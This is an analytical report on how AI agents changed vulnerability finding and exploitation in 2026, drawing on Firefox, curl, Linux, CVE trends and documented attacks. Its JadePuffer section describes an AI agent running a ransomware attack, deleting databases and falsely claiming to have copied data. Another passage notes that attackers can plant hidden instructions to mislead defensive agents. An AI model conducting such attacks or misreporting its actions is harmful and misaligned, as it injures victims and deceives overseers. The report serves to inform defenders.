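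Agents seem to have made rediscovery more common. Lang (2026), an engineer at Red Hat, reports that independent groups using language models report the same flaw while it is still under embargo. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) estimates that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, are now reported more than once. This is a developer's impression of one project, but it is well above most of the 2017 figures.

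Even people using the same model won't find all the same flaws. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran 300 scans to test whether models report the same flaws each time they scan the same JavaScript code. The models reported flaws from the reference list consistently, but their additional findings varied a lot from run to run. Some of those extra findings may be false alarms, but the phpIPAM flaw was real, and leading models found it on some attempts and missed it on others.

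### An illustration with invented numbers

Rescorla's rule treats the public harm as a single quantity, but splitting it up is useful because agents affect only some parts of it. The following calculation covers one flaw over one year, and all its numbers are invented.

Let r be the chance that attackers find the flaw if nobody reports it, e the chance that they exploit it once the fix is public, and u the share of users who have not installed the fix. Everyone is exposed with probability r if nobody reports the flaw, but only the share u is exposed, with probability e, if someone does. Reporting therefore lowers the expected harm when r is greater than e × u.

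Suppose r is 0.06 and e is 0.3 before agents are used, and agents raise r to 0.5 and e to 0.9. The last two columns give the expected number of victims among 1,000 users.

| Case | r | e | u | Victims if unreported | Victims if reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program, before agents | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 60 | 60 |
| Self-updating browser, before agents | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 60 | 30 |
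| Rarely updated router, before agents | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 60 | 240 |
| Self-updating browser, with agents | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 500 | 90 |
| Rarely updated router, with agents | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 500 | 720 |

For the ordinary program, reporting the flaw and not reporting it come out equal. Reporting is right for the browser and wrong for the router both before and after agents arrive, but the choice matters much more afterward. Reporting the browser flaw spares 30 users before agents arrive and 410 after.

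Reporting breaks even when u equals r divided by e. Before agents, reporting makes people safer only if fewer than 20% of users are missing the fix. With agents, that limit rises to about 56%, because in this example r rises faster than e. If agents had raised r only to 0.1, the limit would have fallen to 11%, and the browser would have been only just below it. Agents therefore raise the limit only if they help attackers find unpublished flaws more than they help them exploit published fixes.

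Attackers ignore most flaws, but the calculation assumes that they use every unreported flaw they find, and use it against everybody. The security company VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that AI helped to discover in the first half of 2026 (CyberScoop, 2026). That is 1.3%, about the same as for other flaws. Attackers who ignore a published flaw would probably have ignored it unpublished too, so using this low rate as e would not show that reporting is safe almost everywhere. The invented values of e apply only to flaws that attackers want to use.

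A maker can also fix a flaw without announcing it, which lowers e. Rescorla accepted that this might make hunting worthwhile. He thought makers generally couldn't hide a fix in open-source software, where anyone can read the changes, but perhaps could in closed software by including it in a routine update. He had heard rumours, though, of attackers comparing the old and new versions. This has become easier. Schneier (2026) expects attackers to have a working exploit as soon as an update is out, because AI is good at working backwards from a patch. A silent fix still helps users who update at once, but it no longer hides much from a capable attacker.

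Counting only one year of harm favours silence. Suppose attackers have a 50% chance each year of finding the unreported router flaw. After three years, there is an 87.5% chance that they have found it, so the expected number of victims is 875 in 1,000. If the maker had published a fix at the start, the 200 routers that installed it would be safe, leaving at most 800 victims. Over three years, then, reporting is better even for the router. Rescorla's discount for later harm weakens the case for reporting, as does people's replacement of old routers.

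Secrecy can also fail because of leaks. The WannaCry worm of 2017 relied on a flaw that the US National Security Agency had kept for its own use until somebody leaked it. Reports of flaws can leak too. In October 2026 the makers of PHP, a language that runs a large share of the world's websites, released fixes for two flaws that let attackers run their own code on a server. Willison (2026) notes that exploits had been circulating since the night before because of a leak in the disclosure process. If another hunter is about to report the same flaw, silence postpones the public harm by only a few weeks.

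A flaw report also does no good unless somebody acts on it. In May 2026, profserious wrote in *The 'Mythos Moment'* that makers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws Claude Mythos Preview had found, and called the rest a growing list of exposures.

The router case isn't a reason to stop hunting for flaws. The problem is that four in five owners don't install the fix, and the maker can change that with automatic updates, which Rescorla recommended in 2004. If the share who don't install it, u, fell from 0.8 to 0.5, reporting the flaw would do more good than harm within the first year.

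### Do flaws run out?

If each repair brings a program noticeably closer to having no flaws, hunting has a lasting benefit that the calculation misses. Old code does seem to improve. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter traced the flaws in OpenBSD through 15 versions and seven and a half years. About 61% of the code predated the first of those versions and had not changed since, and 62% of the reported flaws were equally old. Reports of flaws in the old code declined over time, a decline Rescorla had looked for and not found.

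But reports may have fallen only because people had already found most of the flaws they could. Twenty years later, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the same operating system.

The overlap between two hunters' findings can help estimate how many flaws remain, but only if they search independently. If each finds ten flaws in Smallpix and five are the same, there are probably about 20 in all. If none are the same, there are probably many more. But two people who give the same model similar instructions may find the same ten flaws and both miss a hundred others. The duplicate reports that Red Hat and Samba receive are therefore weak evidence that flaws are running out.

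Experiments on Linux suggest that many flaws remain to be found. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) describes how the Arizona State group tried to match the 479 flaws that Mythos had found in the Linux kernel. The group found about 300 with older GPT models. The total rose to about 600 when the group gave the models a better workflow, and to about 1,000 when it taught them the properties of earlier flaws. By then the group was finding flaws faster than it could write reports. Each improvement in method uncovered flaws that the last one had missed, so nobody knows yet how many remain.

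Some people who maintain software expect to find all of its flaws, or nearly all. ISRG (2026), the non-profit behind the web-certificate service Let's Encrypt, guesses that well-funded projects could remove as much as 95% of their existing flaws by the end of 2026. Root Evidence's *AI and the Artisan Vulnerability Researcher* quotes Mozilla's chief technology officer as saying that defects are finite and that people can finally find them all. Root Evidence itself estimates that clearing the world's backlog will take at least a decade and that some flaws will always remain. Schneier predicts that new discoveries will keep rising and then fall, but says nobody knows when.

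Meanwhile, programmers keep adding flaws, and even repairs can introduce them. Ozment and Schechter counted up to one reported flaw per 30,000 lines of new and altered code in each OpenBSD version, and expected the figure to rise as people found more. AI may now be making the problem worse. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier describes AI-generated programs as generally full of vulnerabilities.

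A finite supply of flaws can therefore last forever. Suppose Smallpix has 20 flaws, agents remove half of those present each year, and new features add six. The number falls to 16, then 14, and settles at 12. To get it much lower, the author has to stop new flaws from reaching users. If agents catch half of the new flaws before release, the number settles at six. Hunting before release is also the only kind to which Rescorla's objection never applies, because nobody is running the flawed version yet, so the fix gives attackers nothing to use.

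## Has automated bug hunting speeded up defence so far?

Most of the flaws that agents found in 2026 were in software already in use, where finding a flaw helps only once users have installed a fix. Agents have made finding flaws much faster. A few well-staffed projects have kept up with the repairs, but others still depend on a handful of tired people to make them.

### Firefox

Mozilla fixed an average of 21.5 security bugs a month in its Firefox browser in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) breaks down the April total by source.

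| How the bug came to light | Fixes in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other models in the same harness | about 37 |
| Mozilla's other methods, such as fuzzing | about 37 |
| Reports from outsiders | 41 |

Mozilla's agents therefore account for about 345 of the 423. The other 78 are still more than three times the monthly average for 2025. Outsiders had begun to send Mozilla many more reports, and some of them were probably using AI too.

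Each fix in this count is one repaired security bug, however minor. Of the 271 in Firefox 150, Mozilla rated 180 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw. Mozilla gives this rating when a test produces a recognisable kind of memory error, usually without writing an exploit, and assumes that an attacker could exploit any such error with enough effort. Most of these flaws wouldn't let an attacker take over Firefox on their own, because the browser runs web pages in a sandbox, a compartment with few powers, which the attacker would also need to escape. Nobody knows how many of the 423 could have formed part of a real attack.

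Counting entries in CVE, the public catalogue of flaws, would miss almost all of the project's progress, because Mozilla groups the bugs it finds itself under shared entries. Three entries cover 316 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150.

Mozilla had earlier tried having GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet read risky code, but they raised too many false alarms to use on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic sent it a batch of real flaws. After fixing them, Mozilla built a harness on top of its existing fuzzing system. Like Carlini's scripts, the harness assigns each agent one file to search for a flaw. The agent must then build and run a test that triggers the flaw, which weeds out guesses that nobody can reproduce. Mozilla also had to connect the harness to the rest of its process so that it could recognise duplicates, track bugs and release fixes. When Mythos Preview became available, Mozilla only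 had to swap it into the harness.

This depended on a large staff. More than 100 people contributed code, and others tested fixes and managed the releases. Firefox also updates itself on most machines, so the fixes reached users much sooner than a fix for a household router would.

An earlier design change by Mozilla blocked one of the agents' routes out of the sandbox. Researchers had escaped several times by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla had frozen these templates by default instead of fixing each escape separately. According to their logs, the agents tried this route repeatedly and failed each time.

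Mozilla doesn't think it has found every flaw. The 81 that GPT-6 Cyber found in November suggest that Mozilla was right, though some of them may have entered the code after April. Mozilla plans to have agents check each change as programmers add it.

### curl

curl is a program for transferring data over the internet. It has perhaps 30 billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and much else. No company owns it, and a small team maintains it under Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project almost thirty years ago.

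The share of security reports to curl that described a real vulnerability fell from about 15% in 2024 to about 5% in 2025, as people sent in chatbot-written accounts of flaws that didn't exist. Each one takes moments to produce, but maintainers need far longer to disprove it. The project threatened to ban and publicly ridicule anyone who wasted its time, and at the end of January 2026 it stopped paying bounties, as Tsai recounts in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

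Even then, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a talk Stenberg gave that February, in which he complained about the false reports but acknowledged that the new AI tools sometimes found flaws other tools had missed.

In March the false reports almost disappeared. Stenberg called the new period "high-quality chaos". Between 15% and 16% of reports again described real vulnerabilities, more of the remainder described ordinary bugs, and nearly all the reports showed signs of AI use. Ending the bounties may have discouraged some careless senders, but it can't be the whole explanation, because maintainers of more than 25 other projects, including git, Python and Wireshark, told Stenberg that they were seeing the same thing.

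The better reports still meant more work for curl. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) says that by late May 2026 reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate and twice the 2025 rate. Combined with the shares of reports that were valid, those rates imply that for every 100 reports curl received in 2024, of which 15 were real vulnerabilities, it received roughly 225 in 2025, of which 11 were real. In the spring of 2026 it received about 450, of which 70 were real. Somebody had to read the other 380 and reject them or treat them as ordinary bugs, and that was far more than in either earlier year.

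In *Daniel's week* of April 11, 2026, his regular email to the project, Stenberg called the week "intense". Seven reports had come in, and the team had confirmed one. A month later the pace was far higher. The email of May 18 describes a Thursday when 18 arrived within 24 hours, as many as curl had once received in two months. For each real vulnerability, the team has to:

- reproduce the problem and judge its severity
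- write a patch
- work out when the mistake entered the code
- write a public explanation
- correspond with the person who found it.

In April, Stenberg said he was spending hours a day on reports (Willison, 2026). By late May they took up almost all of his working time, and his wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. He wrote that the pressure was mostly mental. The team could ignore the reports, but it felt responsible for software it had put into so many devices.

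The curl maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. They took holidays, reviewed waiting contributions, and worked on neglected parts of the project. Stenberg (2026) thought the pause might be the project's best decision in a long while. Companies that pay for support could still reach the team, but no new companies signed up.

The reports did lead to many more fixes. The numbers below come from the release notes, with the June figure calculated from curl's running totals.

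| Release | Date in 2026 | Vulnerabilities fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 8.20.0 | late April | 8 |
| 8.21.0 | June | 18 |
| 8.22.0 | early September | 9 |
| 8.23.0 | planned for October 14 | 22 |

These 57 fixes make up almost a quarter of all the security fixes in curl's history. September's total may be low because the July pause delayed some fixes until October.

Few of the flaws were serious. From October 2023 until the autumn of 2026, curl's maintainers rated every new vulnerability low or medium. One of October's 22 vulnerabilities is rated high, and it led them to bring the release forward by a few weeks. SecurityWeek quotes the security company Aisle as saying that curl's easy bugs are long gone, and that the remaining ones are in old or easily forgotten parts of the code.

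### Project Glasswing and the Linux kernel

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview so they could fix important software before attackers had a comparable model. It also offered access to open-source projects through the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports them.

Mythos Preview's results varied widely between projects. It found 271 of the flaws fixed in a single version of Firefox, but its first scan of curl found only one, of low severity. Stenberg attributes this to decades of careful engineering, and ISRG agrees that language models find little in some rare projects. But one scan, even by a very strong model, was a poor guide to how many flaws curl had left. Curl's next three releases were due to fix 49 vulnerabilities, most of which were probably in the code when Mythos Preview scanned it.

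Linux kernel developers were among those who told Stenberg that they were receiving more and better reports. But the kernel's large totals, 479 flaws from Mythos and about 1,000 from the Arizona State group, only count how many flaws were found. If a researcher finds a flaw but nobody has written it up yet, users are as exposed as they were before.

Repairs were slow at first. *The 'Mythos Moment'* estimates that software makers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found. That estimate dates from May, when Glasswing was about a month old and the usual 90-day disclosure window was still open, so it is weak evidence of how many flaws they fixed later.

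VulnCheck, which tracks exploited flaws, found increases in the number of vulnerabilities that individual software suppliers published after Glasswing began. The increases are consistent with wider use of AI, but VulnCheck doesn't attribute all of them to AI. It also doesn't know whether the higher numbers will last or are a temporary surge as new models go over old code for the first time.

### Are there more flaws, or are people finding more of them?

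Greig (2026) reports in *Google*, an article for the news site The Record, that Google's threat researchers counted 5,045 newly published vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, counted more than 67,000 new CVE entries by late September, and experts expected 96,000 by the end of the year, about twice the 48,244 of 2025. *AI Vulnerability Finding* (Schneier, 2026), published in November, gives an unsourced social media estimate of about 100,000, which is close to the experts' figure.

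Such a rise could mean that software is getting worse or that people are searching it better. The age of the flaws helps show which. Two of the Firefox bugs that Mozilla made public were 15 and 20 years old, so they had put users at risk long before anyone counted them. Stenberg suggests tracking age to see whether tools have cleared out a program's old flaws. Once they have, they should find only recent ones, and the average age should fall towards zero. When he plotted the ages of curl's vulnerabilities in the spring of 2026, the curves hadn't started to fall. In curl, at least, people were still mainly uncovering old mistakes.

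Some of the growth also began before agents were good at this work. Submissions to the US national vulnerability database rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. A few suppliers, including Oracle and the router maker Totolink, account for many of this year's entries, so the total is a poor guide to a typical program. The number of entries is also an unreliable count of flaws, because Mozilla can put more than a hundred bugs under one entry.

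However, new software adds new flaws. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports that Google tracked more than 1,500 vulnerabilities disclosed this year in AI-related software. Of these, 782 were in frameworks for building and running agents. Most of these frameworks are only a few years old.

### How serious are the flaws that AI finds?

These counts come from a larger study, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026). The group compared the vulnerabilities that AI had probably discovered with the rest. It looked at what each flaw would let an attacker do, and rated the risk on its own scale instead of using the industry's usual scores. Mascellino gives the main results.

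| | Probably found by AI | Other vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Lets an attacker run code remotely | 50% | 26% |
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| Higher than medium (the remainder) | about 3% | about 3% |

The flaws AI found were about twice as likely as those in the comparison group to let an attacker remotely run code on a victim's machine. But the two groups differed only in their shares of low-risk and medium-risk flaws, and the most dangerous flaws were equally rare in both.

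Google thinks much of the difference arises because researchers tend to point their agents at critical infrastructure rather than scan broadly. A person who examined only such targets by hand would also find more serious flaws than average, so the comparison can't show that agents are better than people at finding serious flaws in the same program. The comparison also relies on finders to disclose that they used AI. Google says that public data undercounts AI's discoveries, and people who send reports to curl rarely name their tools, which suggests that the undercount is large. Many flaws in the right-hand column may therefore belong in the left-hand one.

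One of the study's cases shows how a useful discovery can lead to harm. An agent from Hacktron AI, working on its own, found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust software that companies use for remote access to their machines. Attackers could exploit the flaw without a password. Within four days of its publication, Google saw one group exploiting it, and five more followed within the week. They stole data and installed cryptocurrency miners. Rescorla worried about this sequence in 2004. However, the same attackers might soon have found the flaw themselves.

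### Where repair slows down

Automation has helped defenders most with checking reports. Mozilla's agents run a test to prove each bug they report, so its engineers receive a demonstration with every report. Such tests work well for memory errors, but less well for flaws like the one involving private albums in Smallpix, because those depend on what the owner meant to allow.

Using more tools doesn't necessarily settle such cases. *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026) reports data from Contrast Security, which sells application protection. The AI tools it compared had only one finding in twenty in common. A team that ran several would get lists that barely overlapped and would still have to decide which findings were true. Contrast has a commercial interest in showing that scanning is not enough, but the result is similar to that of Snyk's experiment, where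 scans also varied.

Writing a fix is harder to automate than finding a flaw, because a fix is harder to check. Suppose an agent changes Smallpix so that the photograph with the 5,000-character caption no longer crashes it. The original test now passes, but another photograph might still reach the same mistake by a different route, or the change might cut off honest users' captions. To check the fix, somebody has to consider every way into that part of the code and everything that relies on it.

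Developers are building tools that repair flaws as well as find them. A US government contest that ended in 2025, the AI Cyber Challenge, gave teams flawed versions of curl and other open-source programs. According to Stenberg's *A gold ceremony to remember*, the teams' tools had to find the flaws and write patches, which rivals could then try to defeat. Google uses an agent called Big Sleep to find flaws and another, CodeMender, to repair them. But Stenberg wrote in 2026 that even modern tools sometimes suggest incomplete or plainly faulty fixes. People make such mistakes too. In Lbath and colleagues' survey, 7% of security fixes failed. An agent that makes mistakes could therefore still be useful, as long as reviewers could catch them without redoing the work.

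ISRG also recommends having a model search the rest of the program for variations on the mistake before each release. Attackers can learn from a published fix what kind of error the programmers tend to make, then run the same search. The extra check makes the repair safer but gives the maintainer more work.

A finished fix then has to wait for a release. The curl project promises to fix every confirmed vulnerability in its next release. Its recent releases have been six to ten weeks apart, so a flaw confirmed just after one release can wait more than two months for the next, even if the patch takes only an afternoon to write. Releasing more often would shorten the wait, but every release needs testing, and every user has to install it. ISRG advises projects to automate releases as far as possible, partly to reduce the work for maintainers. It expects that projects without the money for AI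 audits, the staff to write fixes or a way to get updates to users will become easy targets.

Money would help with some of this. Stenberg has asked the companies that build curl into their products to pay for support, so the project can employ more developers. He doesn't expect much to change.

Maintainers often can't influence the slowest step. While curl was preparing its October release, Debian's *CVE-2026-18924* listed a memory flaw in curl's library as fixed in the development branches of Debian, a widely used version of Linux. Versions 12 and 13, which are meant for everyday use, were still vulnerable.

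Some copies are harder to update. Staff at a large US power company found an old copy of the same library in a Windows system folder. A scanner had identified several known vulnerabilities in it, which curl's developers had already dealt with. The staff asked the developers to update the copy, but Stenberg told them this was impossible. Thousands of Windows programs come with their own copy, each built differently, and replacing one with a standard version would probably crash the program that uses it. The company had to work out which program had installed the file, then get a new version from that program's maker.

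### Are fewer people being harmed?

Google counted 127 flaws that attackers exploited in 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, a rise from about 10.5 a month to 18. Most of the growth came from flaws that already had a fix. Attacks on zero-days rose more slowly, from eight a month to 11, although there were 22 in August.

The repairs may still have helped, because attackers have new tools too and might have carried out even more attacks if Mozilla and others had fixed fewer flaws. The number of published flaws also grew faster than the number of exploited ones, so a given flaw was less likely to be exploited. That could be because defenders fixed flaws before attackers could use them, or because many of the additional flaws were never worth exploiting.

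VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* that the evidence so far suggests the best models are more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. He relies on the finding that attackers had exploited only 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws. But that count includes only reported flaws, and attackers don't report what they find. Garrity also called AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today", according to The Next Web. Happe and colleagues instead expect attackers to gain more in the short term because attacking costs so much less than defending, though defenders may benefit later.

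Counts of exploited flaws are also a weak measure of harm. VulnCheck recorded 495 in the first half of 2026, several times Google's total for a longer period, so the number depends heavily on who is counting and what they include. Each flaw counts once, whether attackers used it against a single office or, as with the MOVEit flaw, against some 2,000 organisations. To learn whether automated hunting has protected people, someone would have to compare the victims of attacks on heavily audited programs with the victims of attacks on similar unaudited programs over several years.

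curl's month off was a small, accidental test of the opposite policy. The maintainers turned away every report in July, and no emergency forced them to reopen early. When Stenberg looked back on it in August, he didn't know whether attackers had gained anything from the pause, though he said it would surprise him.

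## How much does the same automation help attackers?

Mozilla and curl publish what agents find in their software, but attackers don't publish their results, so most of what is known about their use of agents comes from attacks that investigators caught. These cases probably over-represent careless attackers. By the autumn of 2026, they showed that criminals and spies were using agents on real targets. In the two best-documented attacks, the agents got in through a neglected server and through banks' side services, and didn't need a browser exploit.

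### Why small targets used to be safer

Poorly protected software has survived for years partly because few skilled people were attacking it. An expert may need weeks to write an exploit, whether it targets a browser used by billions of people or an appointment system used by perhaps a few hundred clinics. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that this effort doesn't depend on how many people use the software. Attackers therefore concentrated on valuable targets or ran crude automated attacks against everybody.

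In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, Ptacek argues that every company in North America came to rely on the scarcity of expert attention. Owners accepted weak routers and printers as a normal part of doing business. Ptacek expects attackers with agents to target everything instead of choosing targets carefully. Regional banks and hospital chains own a lot of this equipment, and fixing some of it requires someone to drive to the site and press a button.

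Attackers don't need very good agents, because an attack is worth trying when the chance of success multiplied by the payoff exceeds the cost of the attempt. In the following example, with invented numbers, a criminal considers attacking small clinics that would each pay a $20,000 ransom.

| | By hand | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt | $10,000 | $100 |
| Chance of success | 40% | 1% |
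| Average income from one attempt | $8,000 | $200 |
| Average profit from one attempt | −$2,000 | $100 |

If the agent attacks 5,000 clinics, it breaks into only 50 but earns $500,000 after costs, while the expert loses money despite succeeding far more often. The agent's cost is plausible, since GPT-6.2 Astra's break-ins at the much better defended Zero Energy network cost a median of $168.

After a break-in, someone may still have to negotiate with the victim and launder the money. In this example, the attacks become unprofitable if that work costs more than $10,000 per successful break-in. Zhuo and colleagues expect agents to take over some of the work that follows a break-in too. Criminals have favoured ransomware partly because it works in much the same way on every victim, whereas working out what else was valuable on each network took too long. An agent that can read documents, images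 and recordings could identify what is valuable on every victim's network. It could also use a neglected device to get into better protected systems nearby.

### A zero-day that criminals made with AI

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described the first zero-day exploit that the group believed an attacker had developed with AI. The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page. It let anyone with a user's password get past the second login check, which usually asks for a code from a phone. The tool's developer had written a mistaken assumption about trust into the program. As with the private albums in Smallpix, nothing crashed, so a fuzzer would probably have missed the flaw.

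The analysts had high confidence that a model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, though they didn't think it was Google's Gemini. They relied on the style of the code, which was as tidy as a textbook example, had many tutorial-style comments, and included an invented severity score. Style is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw.

Several prominent criminals planned together to use the exploit against many victims at once. Google told the tool's maker, which released a fix, and this may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own errors probably hindered them.

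The same Google report describes a suspected Chinese group that ran agents against a Japanese technology firm and a large East Asian cybersecurity platform. But it says attackers mostly use language models for research and troubleshooting, as other people do.

### JadePuffer

Two months later, the security company Sysdig published what it considers the first documented ransomware attack run by an AI agent from start to finish. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes how the agent used a flaw that already had a fix to break into a server running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. The agent collected passwords and keys there, then attacked its main target, a separate server with a company's working database. It encrypted all 1,342 configuration entries on that server, deleted the originals, left a ransom demand and then deleted whole databases.

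Sysdig captured more than 600 pieces of the agent's code. Many contained comments explaining the purpose of each step and which databases were likely to yield the most. When one login failed, the agent identified the problem and produced a working fix in 31 seconds, faster than a person plausibly could have.

The attack was incompetent as extortion. The agent displayed the encryption key once and never saved or sent it, so the victim couldn't recover the data even by paying. The Bitcoin address in the demand appears as an example in programming documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. But the address also belongs to a live wallet, so the attacker may have supplied it. The agent claimed in its comments that it had copied the data to another server before deleting it, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy.

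It isn't clear how much a person contributed. Somebody set the agent up, but Sysdig couldn't see the instructions. Sysdig also doesn't know where the agent got the database's administrator password, which may have been the most useful thing it had. Sysdig sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in alarming people. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026), from Expel, another security company, takes a calmer view. Clark agrees that none of the individual techniques was new or sophisticated, but the victim still lost the data.

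### The South Korean banks

Between late September and early October 2026, an attacker stole customer data from several South Korean financial institutions. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reports that the breaches exposed the data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions. According to Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, Shinhan reported about 25,000 affected customers, whose names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits leaked. KB Kookmin reported 119 and Hana 89.

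The security company CrowdStrike identified two servers behind the attacks on South Korean banks. One, in Hong Kong, was the attacker's main base, and the other hosted ARTEX, a free Chinese program that uses AI to test security. ARTEX can automatically search for vulnerabilities and develop a route of attack (Lee, 2026, *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*). According to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026), the attacker ran it mainly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The attacker got into one bank's loan-inquiry service for brokers and another's mobile system for employees. Both sound like side services, which a bank might watch less closely than its main systems.

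The attacker also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with models from two other companies. The surviving files include questions about where people sell stolen Korean data and a request for help with a security researcher's CV. The CV gave an age of 26, but the attacker had first entered a birth date that implied an age of 19. CrowdStrike has moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. In early October, the police still didn't know whether the attacker was one person or a group.

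President Lee Jae Myung said that AI now lets people hack easily without specialised skills. The bank attacks are consistent with that but don't confirm it, because nobody yet knows how skilled the attacker was or how much help the agent needed.

### How soon do attackers use a published flaw?

An attacker who starts from a published flaw only has to write the exploit, and the best models in ExploitGym sometimes did this within two hours. Google's analysts saw APT45, a North Korean group, send a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published flaws and check demonstrations of them. The analysts judged that the group could hardly have managed so many exploits without AI.

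If writing the exploit takes only hours, the delay before an attack depends mostly on when attackers take an interest. The first group started exploiting the BeyondTrust flaw within four days, and exploits for the leaked PHP flaws were circulating before the fixes came out.

At the other extreme, the agent in JadePuffer's attack used the Langflow flaw from 2025 and another flaw from 2021, and tried a default key that had been public since 2020. Clark argues that agents make it almost free to try every known old flaw against every machine on the internet. An owner who skipped a fix in 2021 and came to no harm may therefore be in more danger now than when the flaw was new.

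A typical time from publication to exploitation would hide both extremes, which need different responses. Stopping an attack within four days of publication requires automatic updates or something close to them, while stopping one after five years requires somebody to notice that the machine exists and needs a fix.

Google's count of exploited flaws rose in 2026, mostly among flaws that already had a fix. The number of published flaws rose even faster, so the increase doesn't show that the chance of exploitation (e in the earlier calculation) is rising. The count also can't show whether attackers are acting sooner or how much of the increase is due to AI.

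### Who gains first?

Happe and colleagues expect attackers to gain more in the short term. Defenders already struggle to install fixes and to detect and expel intruders, and agents let many more people attack. Defenders can use agents too, but an attacker may be able to mislead a defensive agent by hiding instructions in the data it reads. Happe and colleagues think defensive AI may eventually restore the balance.

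They support the forecast with research on attackers who offer a project a patch that looks helpful but contains a hidden flaw. Such an attack cost about a thousandth as much as defending against it, and automated checks caught only around 62% of the attempts. This case is particularly bad for defenders because maintainers have to inspect whatever strangers send them. The cost gap is probably much smaller when a company searches its own code.

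PentesterLab (2026) argued the opposite in March, the day after Ptacek published his essay. It accepted that agents could find hundreds of serious flaws but disputed that attackers had gained the most. Finding a zero-day used to take expertise, luck and persistence, and most software makers didn't have enough of them. Now the author of Smallpix can run an agent on each new version before releasing it. Attackers can't start until the release, and then they have to find something the author's agent missed. The author also knows what the program is meant to do, and one good fix can protect every site that installs it.

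Defenders also have the source code, but this helps them less than it used to. Attackers can read open-source code too. Ptacek considers secrecy the weakest defence for closed-source programs that people download, because agents can work directly from the program itself. But most of a website's code stays on the owner's server. Agents do much worse without the code, so an owner who searches it for vulnerabilities first should have a real advantage.

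South Korea's banks had limited freedom to use that advantage because rules separating their internal networks from outside ones restricted their use of external AI and security services. Regulators had been discussing looser rules since June so that banks could find vulnerabilities faster, but the attacks came first. The chairman of the Financial Services Commission, Lee Eog-weon, admitted that the response had been inadequate even in some very basic areas, and said the country had no choice but to use AI for defence. Looser rules might not have prevented the breaches, since the banks would still have had to examine the right services and fix what they found.

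Both forecasts can be right, because they fit different kinds of software.

| Software | Who can search it first? | How does a fix reach users? | Who probably gains first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-updating browser | The maker, before release | Automatically, within days | Defenders |
| A company's own website | The owner, who alone has all the code | The owner changes the server | Defenders, if the owner looks |
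| Component copied into many products | The maintainers, if they have time | Each product's maker has to update its copy | Attackers |
| Router or hospital device | The maker, before sale | The owner installs it, sometimes on site | Attackers |
| Server that nobody looks after | Anybody | It usually doesn't | Attackers |

Most organisations own several of these, and an attacker needs only one way in. A hospital whose browsers update themselves overnight may still have a ten-year-old device on the same network. This makes the attacker-first forecast more convincing for the next few years, even though defenders have already gained a lot in software like Firefox. How long that forecast holds depends largely on how quickly owners update, replace or disconnect old equipment.

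### Would attackers have these tools anyway?

Zhuo and colleagues call attacks by AI agents inevitable. They argue that an AI company's safeguards can't stop someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines, or who has the skill to build an attack agent.

Several attackers have managed without the strongest American models. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a spying group that used the same free tool as the bank attacker, along with DeepSeek and another commercial model, against several high-value targets. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, examined the logs of another attacker, whose agent also ran mainly on DeepSeek. The agent looked for vulnerabilities, downloaded public exploits and tried them on its targets. The attacker had opened Claude Code only to test connections and settings. Happe and colleagues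 mention that somebody also used an open-source harness to hack Thailand's finance ministry autonomously. Withholding an American company's best model would probably have made little difference to these attacks.

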